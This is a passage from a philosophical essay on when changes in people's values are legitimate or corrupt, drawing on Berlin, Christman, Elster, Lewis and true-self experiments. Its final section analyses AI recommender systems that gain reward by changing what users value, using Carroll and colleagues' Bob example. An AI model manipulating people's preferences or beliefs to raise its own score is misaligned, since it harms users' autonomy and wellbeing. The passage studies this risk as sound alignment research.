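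Alexander thinks people learn morality in the same way. A utilitarian, a religious believer and someone who believes in strict moral rules can all agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. He gives deliberately ridiculous examples of what two of them would do with unlimited power. The utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the religious believer would have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares these moralities to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track, where it makes no difference which train you are on, and then go to opposite ends of the region.

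Alexander finds the same divergence in himself. His own morality amounts to following every line at once, which is possible only on the stretch they share. Beyond that stretch, any line he follows takes him away from the others, and he finds all the destinations awful. He regards this as a problem for subjectivists like himself, and says that people who believe in independent moral facts should simply do what is right. But those people still have to find out which line is right, and they can't learn that from everyday cases, where all the lines coincide.

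*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives a less fanciful example. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's well-being consists of good experiences, of getting what she wants, or also of things like knowledge and friendship. At present this disagreement hardly affects how we should help people, because money, education and health are useful on all three views. But a civilization that could design new kinds of beings might create ones that felt constant bliss but had no friends and understood nothing. This could be a magnificent achievement if well-being consists only of good experiences, and a waste of nearly everything if it also includes knowledge and friendship.

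A reader of Alexander's essay suggests a cautious way to choose. A person could keep several versions of her values that agree in ordinary cases, and pick the option whose *lowest* score across those versions is highest. If the woman with 100 units isn't sure whether music's weight is 0.51 or 0.49, and value is linear, she would split the units evenly under this rule. The split scores 50 under both versions, and no option scores more than 51 under either. She gives up at most one point to avoid losing a value by accident, although this protection depends on her having included the right versions.

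### Whether other people's values would ruin the future

In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky argued that losing a single human value could make the future worthless. A powerful agent that never got bored, for example, might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. One that placed no value on consciousness might build a busy civilization with no conscious beings to enjoy it.

Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) reconstructs an argument that slightly wrong values could lead a very powerful agent to worthless results. Within the limited range of options people usually consider, such values may recommend much the same things as the right ones. A very powerful agent can search a far larger range, where this correlation may break down. If it does, the option that scores highest on the wrong values will be no better by the right values than a random arrangement of matter.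 In discussions of AI, people often call such a result "paperclips".

Carlsmith asks why the argument should apply only to AI. Some of his friends would be content to repeat the best experience endlessly, or to spend their lives in a simulation. If they would still think so after reflection, their ideal future seems to be worthless by Yudkowsky's standards. Classical and negative utilitarians have much in common, but the classical utilitarian's ideal is a universe full of bliss, while the ideal of the negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, could be an empty one. The same reasoning applies to a person's future self, because reading a book or falling in love could change her values slightly. If a good future requires exactly the right values, she can trust nobody but her present self.

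Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He says some common assumptions about AI lead toward it, but he thinks many humans would create a future far better than paperclips.

A second person in the two-goods example might give music a weight of 0.49 and friendship 0.51, also with linear value. Left in charge, he would spend all 100 units on friendship, while the first woman would spend them all on music. She rates his choice at 49 and her own at 51, so he gives her 96 per cent of the most she could have had. People can therefore recommend opposite extremes and lose very little under each other's rule.

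She does much worse if her goods multiply. Maximizing 0.51 ln(x) + 0.49 ln(100 − x) is the same as maximizing x^0.51 × (100 − x)^0.49, which is zero if either good is missing. She would never let music crowd out friendship herself, but a ruler who cared only about music would reduce the product to zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the whole future may be a product of this kind, with factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If four factors score 0.9 and a fifth scores 0.05, their average is 0.73 but their product is only 0.03.

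How dangerous other people's values are thus depends partly on whether they differ from ours in emphasis or leave something out. Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace, who compares values to faces. A face without a nose looks nothing like a normal face, but AI systems that learn to produce faces hardly ever leave out the nose. People likewise learn their values from broadly similar lives, so they may seldom lack a whole value that others have. Carlsmith's friends show that some people do. They might change their minds on reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and the evidence on convergence so far gives it little support.

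The better reply is that no one has to optimize the whole future for one person's values. We live peacefully with people whose ideal universe might appal us, partly because laws, rivals and limited resources stop them from creating it. A reader of Carlsmith's essay adds that if every powerful agent with different values made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would too, which seems false. But dividing power helps only if some of the powerful care about good things, since a world split between rulers who want staples and rulers who want drawing pins would be little better than one full of paperclips.

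People with different values could also trade. And even if only a narrow range of futures is close to the best, Forethought points out in its companion essay that humanity might reach one by aiming for it, just as engineers have built many aeroplanes although very few arrangements of metal can fly. A future that falls far short of the best need not be bleak, either. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one contributor warns against treating a world with a tiny fraction of the best possible value as barren, because our own world with all its pain removed could be such a world.

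### Loss or correction

Suppose one value has crowded out the others in a person, and she is content. Pluralists about value, such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, would say that she has probably lost something. Queloz contrasts their view with monism, which holds that only one thing is ultimately valuable for its own sake. Monists typically conclude that all good things are compatible and that a single scale can measure them. Pluralists deny this. Justice and mercy are different goods, and a judge who is right to show mercy still gives up some justice. On this view, if the judge stops caring about justice, the conflict disappears because he no longer sees what he gives up by showing mercy. Pluralists don't think choices between such goods have to be arbitrary. A judge can have good reasons to put mercy first in a particular case without measuring both goods on one scale.

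Susan Wolf's article "Moral Saints" (1982) is about a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. He is so busy helping others that he has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. Wolf thinks a good life can lack any one of these things, but she finds a life with none of them "strangely barren". In her example, an admirable value crowds out the others, so the loss can't be blamed on a bad value.

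G. A. Cohen argued in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011) that if a valuable thing exists, we have reason to keep that very thing, even when we could replace it with something slightly more valuable. He had in mind things like the Oxford college where he worked, so applying the argument to a person's love of her friends is a further step. If that step is sound, she has a reason not to abandon friendship for a gain of 2 per cent, though a large enough improvement could outweigh it. The argument applies only to valuable things, and Cohen, a lifelong egalitarian, did not want to conserve injustice.

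Monists can reply that the woman has corrected a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, monist utilitarians must regard friendship and knowledge as valuable only because they contribute to happiness. On this view, someone who stops valuing them for their own sake has lost nothing that mattered, like someone who stops being afraid of black cats.

Neil Sinhababu makes an argument of this kind in "The Epistemic Argument for Hedonism". He argues that people disagree so widely about morality that most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable. But introspection reliably shows us what our experiences are like, and he thinks it shows us that pleasure is good. He concludes that we should keep our belief in the goodness of pleasure and give up our other moral beliefs. The weak point is the step from how pleasure feels to the claim that it is good,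 since people dispute that claim too. Still, his case for dropping the other values doesn't rest only on the appeal of a shorter list.

Other hedonists try to account for the pluralists' examples. Ben Bramble, in "A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being" (2016), argues that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it affects her experiences, but he also stresses the importance of diversity in her pleasures. A hedonist like him can agree that a life of endlessly repeating one wonderful experience would be poor, and that Wolf's saint is missing something, while holding that only pleasure matters in the end.

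Pluralists also accept that losing a value can be an improvement. A man who stops caring about family honour, and so no longer wants to kill his sister's lover, has lost a value, and hardly anyone would regret that. Whether a loss is an improvement depends on whether the value was worth having, and neither of the two processes that reduce many values to one gives any evidence about that. Honesty doesn't become worthless because including it makes a theory longer, or friendship because its weight is 0.49. A monist may be right that the woman's change was a correction, but he needs a separate argument to show it.

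### Variety between people

People can each gain a wider range of values while becoming more alike. Imagine a town where the violinist cares only about music, the nurse only about her patients and the priest only about God. Each has narrow values, but the town as a whole has varied ones. If all three adopted the same balanced mixture of music, care and prayer, each would have richer values, but the town would have less variety.

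Pluralists have a particular reason to regret this. A hermit's solitude and the life of a large, noisy family are both worth having, but nobody can have both in full. Good things that are incompatible in this way can all exist only if different people care about different things.

Monists can value variety too, as a way to find out which value is the right one. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people need "experiments of living", because the best test of a way of life is for someone to try it. If everyone tries the same one, nobody will discover that another would have been better. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that variety may also matter for its own sake. In that case, a future of nearly identical lives, each as good as possible, could lack almost everything of value. But not every kind of variety can be good in itself, since adding a torturer to the town would make it more varied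 but worse.

### When nobody misses what has gone

When one person loses a value, her earlier self can at least object, but when variety between people disappears, there may be no such objection. Suppose the last people who love some old kind of music come to prefer something else, and afterwards nobody misses it. Each of them may have changed willingly and be happy with the change, and people born later will never have known the music.

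Their contentment is weak evidence that nothing was lost. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that future people could engineer their own and their children's preferences so that they are satisfied with mediocre lives. Even a hedonist can recognize a loss that nobody notices, if people would have enjoyed the old music more than what replaced it. If they enjoy the new music just as much, the hedonist will say nothing of value was lost. Someone who extends Cohen's idea to musical traditions may disagree, on the grounds that the old music was worth keeping even if nobody's experience is poorer without it.

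An idealizing subjectivist could call the disappearance of the old music a loss for people if their idealized selves would wish they had kept it. But if Elsa's cult converted everyone so thoroughly that even their idealized selves approved, the subjectivist could say that a great deal was lost by the standards of people before the conversion, but not by the standards of anyone still living.

A lost value is also easier to recover while other people still hold it. Daniel, for example, came to jazz through a friend. If everyone had stopped caring about jazz, he could still have found the recordings, but he would have had less reason to suspect that he was missing anything.

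## Tests for telling legitimate change from corruption

Someone who approves of Daniel's change and objects to Elsa's needs a test that distinguishes the two changes. Philosophers have proposed several, each with a sensible rationale and at least one counterexample.

### Approval before and after

The simplest test is whether the person approved of the change beforehand. Doctors follow a similar rule for surgery, where a patient's later gratitude doesn't make up for operating without consent. The test rejects Elsa's change, since she would have been appalled by it. But it also rejects the change in Ullmann-Margalit's reluctant father, who dreaded becoming like his friends and was happy once he had. And it lets through some bad changes. Suppose a young man joins a militia because he is ashamed of his horror of killing and hopes to lose it. He loses it, as he wanted, and is worse for it.

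A person who approves of a change afterwards has experienced life both before and after it, but a thorough enough influence also produces that approval. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* gives an extreme example, an imaginary preference adjustment machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she is thrilled about that. Her being plugged into the machine is now also the case, so she presumably approves of that too.

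She wanted nobody to tamper with her desires, but Zinke points out that this second-order preference won't protect her if the machine changes it first. The machine can start with her highest-order preferences and work down, so by the time it reaches her ordinary desires, she no longer objects.

Yet changing someone's preferences is sometimes kind. In another of Zinke's examples, a teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents might reasonably encourage an interest in painting or sport. This suggests that we should satisfy the preferences people already have, and change them only when that is impossible. Zinke thinks this rule depends on valuing something like autonomy, so a theory that values only the satisfaction of preferences can't justify it.

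The philosopher Gerald Dworkin tried to repair the approval test by adding a condition. A person must identify with her values after reflecting on them, and she must not have been influenced in a way that makes this identification alien to her. That rules out the machine and the cult, but we still have to work out which influences make an identification alien.

### Influence that would have worked for anything

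Under Carlsmith and Shulman's test, an influence is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, because being persuaded is then no evidence of being right. Parental love is a counterexample, since most parents would have loved a different child just as much, and this gives them no reason to love their own child less. The test seems to suit convictions better than attachments, because a conviction can be false, while merely being fond of something doesn't depend on a claim that could be false. For example, if a cult convinces someone that jazz is the highest form of music, it matters that the cult could have convinced her of the same thing about another genre.

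### Being able to stop

Nora Ammann, the researcher who devised the jazz cases, judges a value change by how far the person steered it and could have stopped it. She calls a change that passes this test legitimate, by analogy with governments, whose legitimacy depends on how they came to power and how they rule. Two people can arrive legitimately at opposite values, just as two parties with opposite policies can both win legitimate elections.

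Her test explains the jazz cases better than the approval tests do, but some good changes can't be stopped halfway. One critic compares them to crossing a rope bridge on which it is dangerous to turn round. Someone might choose such a change knowing what it involves and be glad of it for the rest of her life. Parenthood is like this, because a parent who regrets it in the third month still has a child who depends on her. Ammann accepts that her standard will sometimes forbid improvements. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, for example, because nobody could back out. She thinks abandoning the standard would risk much worse outcomes.

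The ability to stop also matters after the change is complete. *Beyond History* takes up the philosopher Alfred Mele's point that full autonomy concerns both how someone acquired a value and whether she controls whether she keeps it. A man might choose his religion freely and later lose the ability to question it. Nobody chooses the values they acquire in childhood, but an adult can examine a value his parents drilled into him and keep it for reasons of his own.

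But being able to turn back is little help to someone who no longer wants to. The readers of the egoist novel could pick up a book about altruism at any time. They don't, because they think they have outgrown altruism.

### Learning where a value came from

John Christman's historical test is meant to use the person's own judgment without letting her new values decide everything. As Mele describes the account in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to how it developed, or would not have resisted had she attended. Christman adds that her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and that her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In later work, which Quante (2012) assesses in *Autonomous by default*, Christman asks whether the person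 would feel alienated from the value when she considers its history.

The test is harder to pass than approval afterwards because it concerns the origin of the value rather than the value itself. Finley may love jazz and still be disturbed to learn that a company tuned its software to keep users watching. Or Finley may not mind, just as most of us don't mind learning that a favourite song reached us through a record label's marketing.

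Christman noticed that someone can value a thing and still object to how she came to value it. She might love playing the piano but hate the methods of the cruel teacher who taught her. She would have resisted the lessons if she could, so on a strict reading her love of playing isn't autonomous. That seems wrong if she has played with pleasure for thirty years. Similarly, a woman may cringe to discover that she first volunteered at a hospice to impress a man, yet her present concern for the dying may be no less her own.

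Elsa's case depends on the condition about inhibited reflection. She now thinks the drugs and the psychological pressure were a blessing, so she does not reject her history. To exclude her verdict, we have to say that the cult damaged her ability to reflect, but a cult that left her reasoning intact and changed only what she cares about would pass the test. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman also acknowledges the practical worry that requiring self-reflection assumes more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Few of us know where most of our values came from, and we tend to make up flattering stories about their origins.

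### Adapting to a narrow set of options

A fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster took the title of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) from this fable. An adaptive preference, in his sense, is one that a person forms by adjusting to a restricted set of options. Elster thought such preferences were suspect when the adjustment happened without the person's knowledge, as a way of reducing frustration. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as the Stoics recommended.

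The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that measuring people's welfare by their satisfaction underestimates how badly off the long-deprived are, because they may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were generally among the worst-off people in the region. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Only men there could move on to better-paid work, and Jayamma did not protest because she took this to be how things were.

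A change is suspect if the person came to value what she has because she couldn't get anything else. Elsa's change might fail this test if she began to love jazz only after she could no longer leave.

Critics object that this condemns many sensible changes in preference. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences that a person would endorse on reflection, and Zinke's example of the would-be pop star supports his view. She can't sing, so she is better off falling in love with painting, even though she does so only because a singing career was closed to her. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher of disability, objects to using the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss testimony. Many disabled people say that they value their lives as they are and would not want a cure. An outsider who attributes this to adaptation has usually already assumed that disability is bad, and someone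 could use the same reasoning to explain away anyone's contentment with anything.

Everyone's options are limited, and growing up far from an opera house doesn't corrupt a person's tastes. Nussbaum deals with this by listing the central capabilities that everyone should have, including bodily health and control over one's environment. Serene Khader, writing about adaptive preferences in development work, likewise ties the suspect ones to conditions that prevent people from flourishing. Both approaches give plausible verdicts on Jayamma and the pop star, but they rely on judgments about what is good for people, so the test is no longer purely about process.

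### Whether the new values are good

Susan Wolf argues that freedom and responsibility depend on being able to act in accordance with what is true and good, not just on whether one's desires fit together. *Wolf and Christman on autonomy* (Jennings 2000) discusses her theory and Christman's as attempts to stop treating a person's appraisal of her own desires as final.

Judging the new values directly has the advantage of working even after a total conversion. If the cult had taught Elsa to enjoy hurting people, we could conclude that something had gone wrong without examining her gratitude or the state of her reasoning.

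However, we can't always tell whether a change in values was legitimate by whether the new values are good. If a miser's nephew slips a drug into his tea that makes him permanently generous, the miser's values have improved, but the nephew has still wronged him. If another man concludes that he owes nothing to strangers after reading widely and arguing with his friends for years, we can think he is badly mistaken without thinking that anyone, himself included, has corrupted him.

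### The cases side by side

In this table, "yes" means that the case passes the test. Several entries are debatable.

| Case | Approved before | Approves after | Depended on content | Could stop or turn back | Accepts the history | Not forced by narrow options | New values good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elsa | No | Yes | No | No | Only by the cult's standards | Unclear | Yes |
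| Finley | Had no view | Yes | Unclear | Mostly | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Egoist novel | No | Yes | Probably | Yes, but wouldn't | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Parenthood | Varies | Usually | No | No | Usually | Varies | Yes |
| A child's education | Can't say | Usually | No | Hardly | Varies | No | Varies |
| Dopamine patient | No | Not once off the drug | No | Only by stopping the drug | No | Yes | No |

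Daniel and Elsa differ mostly on tests of how the change came about, not on whether they approved afterwards or whether their new values are good. But the tests on which they differ also count against the changes that parenthood and education bring. The dopamine patient fails nearly every test, which is probably why few people find the case difficult. Failing one test means little by itself, since most harmless changes fail at least one.

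The novel is the most awkward case in the table. Its readers can stop reading, they approve of how they changed, and nobody deceived them. Apart from the altruist's objection beforehand, the only real complaint is that egoism is bad to believe in, and an egoist would dispute that.

### A child's education

A child can't consent to the values she will later use to judge her upbringing. If her parents ask her at four whether she wants to become someone who shares her toys, she will say no. If they ask her twenty years later, she will answer using the values they gave her. Leaving her alone doesn't solve the problem, because she will then pick up her values from television and other children.

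In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. The parents feared that high school would draw the children away from the Amish way of life. Justice William Douglas objected that the Court was deciding the children's futures without asking them, and that a child kept out of school might have wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut.

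The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. On his view, adults hold some of a child's rights in trust and should not close off important choices before she is old enough to make them. This adapts the test of being able to turn back. Since the child can't steer her early education, we ask instead whether it leaves her able to revise what it taught her.

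John Stuart Mill's education shows that even a very controlling upbringing can give someone the means to criticise it. His father taught him Greek from the age of three and raised him to be a utilitarian reformer. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about, realised that he would not, and fell into a long depression. Reading Wordsworth helped him recover, and afterwards he thought his father's philosophy had neglected feeling and imagination.

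But an open future isn't neutral. Four years of high school make it easier to become an astronaut and harder to remain Amish, because someone who has seen many ways of life can't easily go back to treating one of them as simply how people live. Feinberg accepted that perfect neutrality was impossible. He also pointed out that asking what the child would want as an adult is circular, because her upbringing helps determine who that adult will be. He answered that the child contributes to her own development from the start, through her temperament and early preferences, and that good parents give these more weight as she grows.

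That seems the best available standard for education, but it depends on the judgment that being able to choose one's life matters more than the security of an inherited one. An Amish parent could reasonably say that this judgment is the point in dispute.

### When a change looks authentic

The arguments so far have relied heavily on intuitions about cases. Psychologists have found that people's intuitions about whether a change expresses someone's "true self" depend a good deal on whether they approve of the result.

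Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) described people who had changed and asked participants whether the new behaviour came from the person's true self. Participants said so more often when the change was for the better. When the change was politically charged, participants' answers followed their own moral views. The samples were fairly small, with 130 people in the first study and 201 in the second.

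In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated both studies with 803 Americans. In the first, each participant read about four changes for the better, four for the worse and four neutral ones, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs, and rated from 1 to 9 how far the changed person was being true to the deepest part of themselves. Good changes averaged 6.81, neutral ones 5.74 and bad ones 5.23. Participants also attributed the change to the true self, a "surface self" learned from other people, or neither. About 65 per cent of those who read about someone overcoming alcoholism credited the true self, compared with 35 per cent of those who read about someone becoming an alcoholic.

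The second study used changes that liberals or conservatives would be expected to favour, such as one person going from sexist to egalitarian and another from atheist to religious.

| Participants | Rating of changes in a liberal direction | Rating of changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The original study found only a small effect of politics, and the replication found a much larger one. The materials were not perfectly balanced, since one of the "liberal" changes was from greedy to generous, which most conservatives presumably welcome too. The first study also had exceptions. In a story about a boss, more people traced the change for the worse to the true self when they had to choose, although their scale ratings still slightly favoured the change for the better.

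The pattern also holds among misanthropes and outside the United States. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues found that people with a low opinion of humanity were more likely to expect a reformed character to relapse. Yet even the most misanthropic participants rated improvements as truer to the person than deteriorations, by 5.92 to 4.10. The researchers then ran the original design in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia, and found the same preference for good changes in all four. The three samples outside the United States came from universities, so they are weaker evidence about those countries as a whole.

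Participants in these studies learned only what someone was like before and after the change, and they might have relied less on their own values if they had known how it came about. But people also rely on their own values when they know quite a lot about someone's psychology. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) discusses an experiment with two versions of a story. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and wishes he didn't. In the other, he believes in discrimination but feels a pull towards equality and wishes he didn't. He rejects the pull on reflection in both versions, so Frankfurt or Lewis would say that he doesn't value what it draws him towards. Participants tended to agree about the first Jim, but they tended to say that the second Jim did value equality.

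In another experiment, participants considered a man who desires other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals tended to say that the belief was not part of his true self, and conservatives tended to say that it was. Knobe has written about a real man in this position, Mark Pierpont. In a collection of responses published by The Dish, *The True Self* (2011), Noah Millman suggests that the real Pierpont is the one in conflict, because the desire and the repression both come from him. This attractive answer implies that it may be a mistake to ask which side is authentic.

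Some verdicts about legitimacy may actually be moral verdicts. When we say that Jambart's gambling wasn't really him and that the confident Tess was the real Tess, we may partly mean that gambling away the family savings is bad and confidence is good. The same may be true of Parfit's Russian, since many people's sympathies reversed when his politics were switched.

The jazz cases hold up better because all three people end up with the same harmless interest. This suggests a way to check any intuition about value change by keeping the process the same and swapping the values. If a student's politics shift at university, for example, we can ask whether we would describe her friends' influence in the same words if she had shifted the other way.

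The experiments don't prove that people are making a mistake. Wolf could say that people are right to connect a person's real self with her capacity for good. But someone who holds that view should defend it openly, and someone who claims to judge only the process by which values change can't rely on a feeling of authenticity.

### Designing the next generation's values

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer and literary scholar C. S. Lewis worried about a generation that could shape all those after it. He imagined that scientific education and control over heredity would one day let a small group of "Conditioners" give people whatever values the group chose. Lewis thought this would give some people power over others, including everyone not yet born, rather than give humanity power over its own nature. Parents at least have to live with the children they shape, but the Conditioners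 would also shape people born after their deaths.

He accepted that teachers had always shaped their pupils, but he thought earlier teachers had passed on a morality that they considered binding on themselves too. He compared them to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the new educators to a poultry-keeper, who makes birds a certain way for purposes the birds know nothing about. The Conditioners would have stepped outside every inherited standard to choose among standards, so only their own passing impulses would be left to guide the choice.

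It seems to matter whether the people doing the shaping are subject to the values they teach. The company behind Finley's videos, for example, doesn't care about jazz. But sincerity isn't enough to make the change legitimate, since the leaders of Elsa's cult may revere jazz as much as she does.

Robin Hanson points out that our ancestors would have condemned many of our values, yet most of us don't conclude that our values are corrupt. An English clergyman of 1650 who could see modern Britain would be horrified that it tolerates atheists, allows easy divorce and lets women govern. If his horror doesn't show that we have gone wrong, then we can't show that our descendants have gone wrong just by being horrified at their values.

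This is a good argument against judging all later values by present ones. But it doesn't show that our descendants' values will be fine, because they will approve of themselves by their own standards, just as we do. In his more recent writing on what he calls cultural drift, Hanson himself worries that societies' values can change in harmful ways when little is left to correct them.

His point about ancestors also strengthens Lewis's warning. If the clergyman's generation had been able to fix the values of everyone after it, it would probably have done so with a clear conscience, and we would be grateful. The point gives less support to Lewis's trust in tradition. Lewis did allow a tradition to improve from within, which he compared to advising someone who likes fresh vegetables to grow his own. He compared changes imposed from outside to telling him to eat bricks. But many changes that we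 now see as natural developments would have seemed in 1650 to be of the second kind.

### Could the tests recognize the abolition of slavery as progress?

Almost everyone now regards the abolition of slavery as moral progress, so it is a fair case for checking whether the tests can identify it as progress without assuming that slavery is wrong.

Approval afterwards can't tell legitimate change from corruption, because a society that had kept slavery would probably approve of having kept it. Approval beforehand can't either, since most slaveholders were against abolition. Enslaved people were in favour, but under this test only the approval of the people whose values are changing counts.

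Tests of process do better because opinion in the same period also moved in the opposite direction, so a test that ignores content can be used to compare the two changes. Many white Southerners of the founding generation had called slavery a necessary evil, but by 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun was calling it "a positive good".

The two changes came about differently. British campaigners collected testimony from sailors and ship's surgeons, published the memoirs of formerly enslaved people such as Olaudah Equiano, and in 1792 sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures. Defenders of slavery could and did reply. In the American South, a mob burned abolitionist mail in Charleston in 1835, and several states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. From 1836 to 1844, the House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. So Southerners who came to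 think slavery was good had much less chance to hear the case against it, and someone could notice this without taking a view on slavery.

Christman's test points the same way. A Southerner who learned that his neighbours had burned the other side's letters would have some reason to question his own opinions. Adaptive preferences matter too. Slaveholders often claimed that enslaved people were content, but even where some appeared content, people who risk a whipping for complaining and see no way out are likely to hide their wishes or scale them down.

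This suggests that antislavery opinion formed in a healthier way, but it doesn't show that the opinion was right. If white Southerners had debated slavery freely for fifty years and ended up agreeing with Calhoun, hardly anyone today would call that progress. Such a debate would also have excluded enslaved people, who had the most to say. We think their exclusion was a grave fault in the process because we think they counted as much as their owners, and that was largely what the argument about slavery was about.

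An idealizing subjectivist could say that slaveholders would have opposed slavery if they had fully understood what it was like to be enslaved. This was probably true of many of them, particularly those who believed in the golden rule but made an exception for their own slaves. Lewis would call their change of mind an improvement from within. But a slaveholder who fully understood what he was doing and didn't care is like Gibbard's Caligula, and no test of how he came by his values will show that he was wrong.

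Abolition was progress because slavery was a terrible wrong. That explanation is simpler and more honest than another that people also give, that abolition brought out what a country had really stood for all along. De Freitas and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants heard about a nation with good laws in some regions and bad laws in others, and tended to say that the good laws reflected its true essence. Americans who say that slavery betrayed their founding ideals may be making the same sort of judgment, since the founders also wrote protections for slavery into the Constitution.

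## How AI systems come to change what people value

The company that built Finley's recommender system rewarded it for keeping people watching. Someone with a new passion watches a lot of videos about it, so the system could earn more reward by making people love jazz, though the company never planned this. Whenever designers reward a system for pleasing people, and its actions can change what pleases them, the system may score higher by changing people than by serving them as they are. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this risk mathematically and use the model to compare eight goals that designers might give such a system. Other researchers have begun to measure how much AI systems influence people in practice, mostly by studying opinions, beliefs and actions rather than values.

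### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Most methods for training AI systems to serve people assume that each person has a single, fixed reward function, which scores every action the system could take by how much the person likes it. The system then looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total score. In the model that Carroll and colleagues propose, an action can change both the outside world and the person's "cognitive state", which determines her reward function from then on. She may therefore give the same action a different score next month than she does today.

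Their main example is Bob. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system stops, he goes back to his original state. His scores depend on which state he is in:

| Who is scoring | Showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

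Suppose the designers want the highest total score, where Bob scores each step by the values he holds at that step. The original Bob gives the first conspiracy theory −100. By the second step he has become a conspiracy theorist, so he gives the second theory and every later one +100.

| Steps so far | Total from always showing them | Total from always doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
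| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

After n steps, converting Bob to conspiracy theories has earned a total of 100n − 200, while doing nothing has earned 10n. A system that plans only two steps ahead will leave him alone, because converting him would earn 0 and doing nothing would earn 20. If it plans three or more steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him and keep him converted.

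Carroll and colleagues call this objective "real-time reward." Recommender systems that learn by trial and error come close to it, because they add up clicks, and each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. The hedonistic chess program rewrote its own goal because a different one was easier to satisfy, and real-time reward gives a system the same incentive to rewrite someone else's goals.

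Even if the original Bob had shown how much he hates conspiracy theories by giving the first one a score of −10,000, converting him would still give a higher total score from the 113th step on. And if he is allowed to exaggerate to protect himself, the converted Bob is too, and neither has a reason to stop. Adding up the scores also assumes that both Bobs use the same scale, which is as doubtful here as it was when Pettigrew averaged the ratings of a person's different selves.

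A change in "cognitive state" isn't always a change in values. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs, moods and tiredness in the term, because the usual techniques that use behaviour to infer what people want can't separate these from what people care about. Bob may value honesty and safety as much as ever but have false beliefs about who threatens them. The system has the same incentive either way, because it earns its points no matter why the scores changed.

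### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous because the original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. The converted Bob would want it always to show them, even if he stopped being one. Because no policy is best by both reward functions, the designers have to decide which Bob should count, and choosing a formula for the system to maximize amounts to making that decision.

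In a second example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone +10. A nudge gets her moving, and once she has energy, she rates further nudges +100 and being left alone −100. She then thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired, though she knows she won't want it then.

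These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone will be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana, or at least less sure that it shouldn't. But a formula that uses only the scores and the effects of each action must treat the two cases alike, so if our different reactions are right, it will be wrong about one of them.

If the difference is justified, it must therefore be by something the numbers don't measure. It could be the process, since a nudge leaves Diana's judgment intact and conspiracy theories may impair Bob's. Or it could be that we approve of exercise and disapprove of conspiracy theories. The experiments on the "true self" suggest that approval plays a larger part than we like to admit.

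The model also represents second-order preferences only indirectly. Its reward functions score the system's actions, not changes from one reward function to another, so they can't directly represent Diana's wish to become someone who enjoys exercise. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring these changes too. This would describe Diana better but would not remove the ambiguity, because conversion could also change Bob's second-order preferences.

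### Why no planning horizon is safe

A system's planning horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up its score. Carroll and colleagues consider a person with two possible reward functions, where only the system can cause the change from the first to the second and nothing can reverse it. They prove that if the system could earn a higher average score per step from the changed person than it could ever earn from the unchanged one, and its horizon is long enough, then every policy that is best under real-time reward will change the person.

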